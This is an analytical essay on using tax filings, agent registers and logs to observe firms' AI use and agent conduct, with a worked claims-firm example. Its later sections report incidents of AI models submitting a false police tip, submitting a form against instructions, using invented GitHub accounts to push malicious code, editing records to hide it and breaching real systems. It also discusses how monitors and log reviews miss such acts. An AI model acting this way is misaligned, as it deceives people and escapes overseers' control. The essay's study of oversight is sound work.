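São Paulo tried to give households a reason to ask for receipts. Under its programme, Nota Fiscal Paulista, consumers who ask for a receipt get part of the tax back and tickets for a monthly lottery. They can look up their receipts online and complain if a shop hasn't reported one.

Naritomi's *Consumers as Tax Auditors* studies a programme that rewarded consumers for asking for receipts. It compares retailers with wholesalers, which sell mostly to other firms and so were less exposed to the programme. Over four years, the programme raised retailers' reported revenue by an estimated 21%. Firms reported 3% more revenue after the first complaint against them, and people who won as little as $5 asked for receipts more often for at least six months. Retailers also reported higher expenses, but not by enough to cancel the extra sales. Tax revenue rose by 9.3% after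 subtracting the cost of the rewards.

Invoicing rules can lead firms to report more revenue even without prizes. In *Impact of the Implementation of NFC-E and the Nota Premiada Bahia Program*, Escolástico (2026) estimates that compulsory electronic invoices for sales to consumers raised firms' reported revenue by 6.75% in the Brazilian state of Bahia.

A government could reward businesses for reporting their AI bills when they have no tax reason to do so, as with European insurers that can't reclaim value-added tax. A 1% credit would pay a firm like the claims firm $6,000 a year to confirm its provider's figure. The credit would also give the firm a reason to overstate its bill, but the two records would then match only if the provider reported, and paid tax on, sales it had never made.

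### What Ecuadorian firms admitted

Matching worked less well in Ecuador. In 2011 and 2012 the tax authority emailed almost 8,000 companies that had declared less revenue than customers, card companies and others had reported for them. It asked them to correct their returns. Carrillo and colleagues found that only 1,265 companies had filed a correction. Some emails never arrived. The law also allowed prosecution for ignoring a notice only if an official had delivered it by hand, which the authority couldn't afford to do for everyone.

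In the first round, the email didn't give the amount that outsiders had reported, and companies that raised their declared revenue did so by only 36 cents for each missing dollar. When the email gave the amount in later rounds, the increase was 93 cents. More than a third of the companies that filed corrections matched the official figure exactly.

These companies also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Taxable profit therefore rose by less than four cents per dollar of missing revenue. The companies most often listed the new costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which officials could check only with a full audit. Naritomi cites a study by Joel Slemrod and colleagues that found a similar offset, and suggests that costs are harder to invent under a value-added tax, where the credit one firm claims must match tax that another firm owes.

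For a tax collector, Ecuador's result was close to failure. It might be more useful to an official who only wants to know how much AI a firm buys, since the corrected returns roughly matched the figure that outsiders had reported. But companies admitted to little more than the amount in the email, even though outsiders' reports didn't cover all their sales. If the claims firm bought $600,000 of inference from its provider and another $100,000 through a foreign affiliate, a letter about the $600,000 would probably get it to confirm only that amount.

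Some Ecuadorian companies had left out costs that could have reduced their tax. Suppliers and customs had reported higher costs than the company itself in 26% of all returns, and in 5% of returns from companies that owed tax. Carrillo and colleagues explain that auditors look at profit relative to sales, which gives companies a reason to make both sales and costs look small. The claims firm might also leave out costs if it thought a large AI bill would attract attention. Leaving $100,000 off its return would add $21,000 to its tax, which it might consider worth paying if it feared a new levy on automation.

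### The claims firm, matched twice

In the table, the claims firm first buys inference from its provider and then runs an open-weight model on two servers of its own, with one extra engineer. It charges $9 a claim in both cases.

| Record | Buys from a provider | Self-hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's return | $600,000 and 40 billion tokens | None |
| AI line on the firm's tax return | $600,000 | $0 |
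| Bank payments to providers | $600,000 | $0 |
| Deduction for new servers | None | $800,000 in the first year |
| Employees | 12 | 13 |
| Sales | $18 million | $18 million |
| Agent register | One "claims service" | One "claims service", or no entry |

When the firm buys from a provider and reports honestly, every total agrees. Officials learn that it spends $50,000 on AI per employee, and they can compare that with the payroll returns from when it had 200. Several discrepancies would raise a flag:

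- If the provider reports $600,000 and the firm lists $400,000, the firm has probably put the rest under another heading.
- If the firm lists $600,000 and the provider reports $400,000, the provider may be hiding sales or the firm may have a fake invoice.
- If the bank reports $600,000 and both companies report $400,000, they may have agreed on a false figure, or the firm may have bought something else from the same company.
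- If the firm spends $600,000 and has no entry in the register, it may be running agents that it should have registered.
- If the firm has an entry and no AI spending, it may be running its own model, getting AI as part of a software package, or forgetting to delete an old entry.
- If AI spending falls to zero while sales and headcount stay the same, the firm has probably moved the work to its own servers or an affiliate.

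Many mismatches would be innocent. If the provider counts December's bill in December and the firm counts it when it pays in January, their totals can differ by a month's spending. If a firm buys through a reseller, the provider lists the reseller as its customer, so the reseller would have to file a return as well.

If the firm starts hosting its own AI, officials will flag it in the year it leaves its provider, because its AI spending drops to zero while it still settles 2 million claims. After that, the buyer, seller and bank totals are all zero, so they match. If the firm honestly keeps its register entry, officials will flag it every year for having an agent but no AI spending. It can stop their letters by deleting the entry, even though it still uses the agent.

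None of these checks would flag a competitor that had run its own model from its first day. Officials could add a test for firms with high sales per employee and no AI spending, since $18 million from 13 people is about $1.4 million each. That test would also flag property companies and commodity traders, so officials could use it only to decide whom to ask. Returns from chip sellers would help, but they have the gaps already described.

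### How the schemes compare

The five properties that make wage reports hard to falsify are also useful for comparing the other schemes. The scores are judgements about how each scheme would probably work for a firm like the claims firm.

| Scheme | Second report | Opposed interests | Hard to duplicate | Money leaves the firm | Person to question | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage reports | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Each worker has a Social Security number and sees what the firm paid, though both can gain by hiding wages. |
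| Robot taxes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | A manufacturer can confirm the sale of a factory robot, but nobody receives an imputed wage and software has no serial number. |
| Layoff disclosure | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | Dismissed workers can confirm that their jobs went, but they may not know why and usually gain nothing by arguing. |
| Token taxes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | Customers pay for tokens, but the provider usually files one total and can count the same text in several ways. |
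| Agent registers | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | A verified company code is hard to copy, but the firm decides how many agents to list and who answers for them. |
| Provider returns | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Two companies with tax numbers report the same payment, but few people in either know what the AI did. |

Provider returns are the most similar to wage reports because both are based on a payment between two parties that officials can identify. Most of that advantage disappears when a firm runs its own model, because it then pays no one else for inference. Token taxes would score better if they were designed as a value-added tax with a separate line for AI.

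Registers score worst, but they can still make matched records more useful. If an entry names a verified company, officials know whom to ask about the AI behind a $600,000 bill. A layoff notice that cites AI as the cause would be more convincing if the firm's AI spending had risen in the same quarter.

### What matching would cost

Companies would object first to the loss of commercial secrecy. Dividing a customer's bill by its tokens gives the average price it pays, which providers and their customers mostly keep private. The tax office would have nearly a full price list for the industry. If the claims firm's line leaked, its insurers could work out that it spends 30 cents on inference for each claim they pay it $9 to handle. Leaving out the token count would keep prices private, but officials then couldn't tell whether a lower bill meant a cheaper model or fewer claims.

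Customers may worry more about their conversations with the model. Britain's Finance Bill 2026–27, which Parliament hasn't passed yet, would widen the definition of digital information used in tax checks. Advisers think it could cover chatbot conversations that helped to produce a tax figure, according to IBTimes UK's *UK HMRC Could Ask AI Platforms to Hand Over Taxpayer's Tax Chat*. Eastern Eye's *Your AI chatbot history could become part of a tax investigation* reports that software and cloud companies could also get requests about their customers. HMRC replied that it can ask only where it already has a legal basis, and that it doesn't plan to go through everyone's use of language models.

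A provider return would contain yearly totals and no conversations, so on its own it would be less intrusive than a wage statement, which lists a named person's pay. But officials could use a mismatch in the totals as a reason to ask for the conversations. The claims firm's conversations with its model include photographs and accounts of other people's accidents. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by limiting officials to invoices and bank records when they follow up a mismatch.

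The burden on small firms should be modest, because the provider does most of the reporting. Faivre and Cen argue more generally that filing taxes is already part of running a business, so they expect even small firms could often meet a new tax duty without hiring a compliance team. A bakery that pays $240 a year for a chatbot would still get a copy of a return to check, unless a minimum threshold exempted it.

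But the threshold would have to be low. If the claims firm switched to the model that costs $12,000 a year, a $20,000 limit like the one for payment apps would exempt it, even though it would still settle 2 million claims. Under a $2,000 limit, the firm could avoid being reported by its providers if it split the $12,000 evenly among seven of them, each of which would bill it about $1,714. Its bank could still add up the seven payments if they all came from one account.

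## What the records show of an agent's conduct

Suppose the claims firm hides nothing. Its agent is on the register, its provider reports every token, and the agent signs every payment order it sends to the bank. In March, someone at the firm instructs the agent to reject a hail claim if the customer photographed the damage more than two days after the storm. The insurance policies contain no such rule. The instruction affects 1% of claims, or 20,000 a year. At $2,300 each, the insurers keep $46 million a year that they owe their customers.

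None of the routine records would look odd. Rejecting a claim takes about as much reading as paying it, so the token count would barely change. The bank would get 1% fewer payment orders, which good weather could explain. To find out what had happened, an official would need to gather four facts from different places.

| Fact | Best record of it | In the hail case |
|---|---|---|
| That an agent ran | The provider's return | 40 billion tokens a year, as before |
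| What it was permitted to do | The register and the insurers' login records | Settle or reject claims |
| What it did | The claim files, which the firm and the insurers hold | 20,000 rejections, each with a plausible reason |
| Who decided | The history of changes to the agent's instructions, if the firm keeps one | One new line, saved from an engineer's login |

Token taxes and registers deal with the first fact and part of the second. In several incidents in 2026, the operators knew exactly which agents were involved, but the other facts still took weeks or months to come out.

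### A tip to the Philadelphia police

The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted an invented sighting through a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. In the form, sent at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the model claimed to recall seeing a person who matched the description near the scene and asked the police to get in touch.

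Anthropic was running an automated test in which its Claude model thought up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. During the test, Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. According to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, the police had never received the tip but then found it in the website's records, labelled as spam. The site had held a record of the tip for 81 days, but nobody there knew that software had written it.

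If the form had carried an agent identifier, the police would have known in July that an agent had sent it and might have traced it to Anthropic, but the identifier wouldn't have shown that the sighting was false.

It is also unclear whether the model had permission. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. In a separate run, the same model submitted a form after Anthropic had told it to stop before submission, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*. That broke an instruction, but the form's recipient couldn't have known, because the instruction was in Anthropic's files.

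Nobody seems to have decided to mislead the police. The closest human decision was Anthropic's choice to run the test on live websites under those rules. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases, some on US government websites, as having minimal real-world impact. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* reports that the police found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems and that Anthropic ended the test. But the police called the two-month delay "unacceptable", and they had learned of the tip only because Anthropic told them.

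### Acting under other names

In the same month, an AI agent used invented people to pressure a volunteer who maintained an open-source project on GitHub to approve a malicious code change.

The agent was taking part in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI deliberately left the internet open and ran the models without the developers' filters against misuse, to measure everything they could do. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible within its intended limits. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only invited organisations can use, took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting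 incident* (2026) reports that these 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI cautions that the public can't use the models in this configuration and that it doesn't know how likely this behaviour is elsewhere.

The public record on GitHub was misleading. One agent had several accounts, each of which looked like a person's. Later agents followed the instructions it left for reusing those accounts, so one account could also represent several agents. When someone publicly questioned the code change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI could work out what had happened from its own transcripts of the runs, which the maintainer couldn't see. If AISI had registered the agent, the entry would have been accurate but wouldn't have helped the maintainer, because the invented accounts would have carried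 no identifier.

The Estonian e-resident who has Claude deal with the tax authority has it work under his real identity, and ERR News reports that he has described the arrangement openly. Suppose one of his returns overstated his expenses. The authority would have the return and the name of the person who had approved it, but it couldn't tell whether he had asked Claude to inflate the figure, Claude had misread a receipt, or he had typed the number himself. The authority could collect the missing tax without knowing which had happened, but it would probably need to know to decide whether he committed fraud.

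### Asking the agent why

An inspector could ask the agent for its reasons, or read the reasoning it wrote at the time. After the AISI incident, researchers checked how reliable each source was.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers repeatedly edited its notes to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, but this didn't lower the rate of attacks. Models from other companies gave similar but less marked results.

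Anthropic had already run into this problem with its own tests. In July it disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems after a faulty set-up connected supposedly closed tests to the internet. At the time, it said the models had apparently believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September Anthropic wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model had written. In follow-up questions about one incident, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, whereas an inspector needs a model to be more willing to admit it when an outside observer will see them.

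Investigators can rerun an agent, which they can't do with a clerk. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from one point in the AISI transcript, the model began the attack on GitHub in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. An official could give the claims agent 1,000 old hail claims, once with the new line in its instructions and once without. If the extra rejections disappeared without the line, that would be better evidence of the cause than most employees' memories. The official would need the same model and instructions, and still wouldn't know who had wanted the line or why.

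### What employees add to the filings

When the firm had 200 clerks, each handled about 10,000 claims a year. The hail rule would have affected about 100 of those, or two a week. A clerk who knew the policies would probably have noticed by the summer. A customer sees only one rejection and may assume it is correct.

People who notice wrongdoing at work report it fairly often. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of them, compared with 15% for internal audits and 13% for management reviews. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they exposed roughly a quarter of the frauds.

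These are frauds against employers, and mostly thefts, so they are weaker evidence of how often an employee exposes a fraud that benefits the firm, or tells the state about it. Whistleblowers who didn't use a formal channel most often went to their direct supervisor, who in the hail case might have ordered the change. Customers supplied 21% of tips and vendors 11%, and the claims firm would still have customers and vendors after it automated.

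Clerks can also refuse an order. If a manager tells 200 clerks to reject valid claims, some may ask for the order in writing or keep paying the claims. The agent would probably apply the new instruction to every hail claim from the first day. A model might refuse an obviously fraudulent instruction, but this one looks like an ordinary rule about evidence.

Software can stop an agent too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a tool that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's newer detection tools blocked every case in the company's October report, although the company already knew about those cases. But a clerk's refusal protects customers from the operator, while a tool like this enforces limits the operator has chosen. No firm would install one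 to stop an agent from following the firm's own rules.

An agent might itself be the whistleblower. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* discusses tests in which Anthropic's models tried to contact the police about apparent crimes, and predicts that law enforcement will want to keep this behaviour. A claims agent that reported the hail rule would be useful, but police would need a way to tell its report from an invented one like the Philadelphia tip, and the firm could switch to a model that didn't make reports.

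Finally, employees can testify. A clerk can tell an inspector which manager announced the rule, at which meeting, and whether an insurer had asked for it. After automation, perhaps only the engineer and one manager know this. If each has a 1% chance of talking, the figure used earlier for collusion among employees, there is a 98% chance that neither does.

### Do agents leave better logs than people?

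Supporters of automation can reply that an agent leaves a far more complete record than a clerk, who writes a short note in the file and forgets the rest. An agent's transcript can include every document it read and every action it took. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has searched about 40,000 earlier transcripts for similar behaviour. No investigator could do that with years of office conversations.

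The fraud figures give this some support. Frauds uncovered by automated monitoring had lasted a median of seven months, compared with 12 for those uncovered by tips. The two methods probably catch different kinds of fraud, though. Tips also uncovered many more of the cases for which ACFE has loss figures, 341 compared with 50 for automated monitoring.

Searching the logs is harder than keeping them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a batch of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident in that batch, dating from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, flagged 9.2 million and had Claude review those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

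That is a flag rate of 1.9%. If the claims firm's 2 million conversations were flagged at the same rate, officials would have about 38,000 to read. At five minutes each, that is nearly 3,200 hours, or less than two full-time jobs, so a regulator could staff the work. But Anthropic's software searched for things like web addresses, which are easy to spot. A wrongful hail rejection looks like a rightful one to anyone who doesn't know that the policy has no two-day rule. The agent's written reasons can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the most worrying of the four incidents, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

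It also matters who keeps the log. Fraudsters altered electronic records in 28% of ACFE's cases and deleted or withheld them in 17%. In *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test* (McMullen), the head of a company that sells controls for AI agents argues that governments need records of their own. The article's example is an OpenAI agent that in June gained unauthorised access to infrastructure behind a statistics portal at Services Australia, a government agency. The agency learned of this from OpenAI in September. For the hail claims, the insurers could keep a second log that the firm couldn't edit, but they gain when claims are rejected. Giving each customer a copy would be a better safeguard.

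An outsider must also be able to tell whether a log is complete. Insurers number their claims, so if they sent 2 million and the log covered 1.98 million, officials would know 20,000 were missing. Officials would have no such total for messages an agent sent to strangers, like the ones on GitHub.

Finally, the log has to record the agent's actions as well as its account of them. An entry such as "Rejected, insufficient evidence" gives only the agent's account, so the log also needs the command that closed the claim in the insurer's system, which the insurer can confirm. If each entry also listed the version of the instructions in force, an official could sort the rejections by version and see that they rose sharply on the day in March when the new line appeared.

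Even a log that met all these conditions would add little to administrative visibility if it stayed on the firm's servers, because officials would open it only once they had a reason to investigate. Sending them every transcript would solve this, but it would intrude on customers' privacy far more than occasional requests after a mismatch in the totals. And if the manager asked for the hail rule over lunch, officials could use the log to trace the rule only to the engineer's login, and would have to ask the engineer where it came from.
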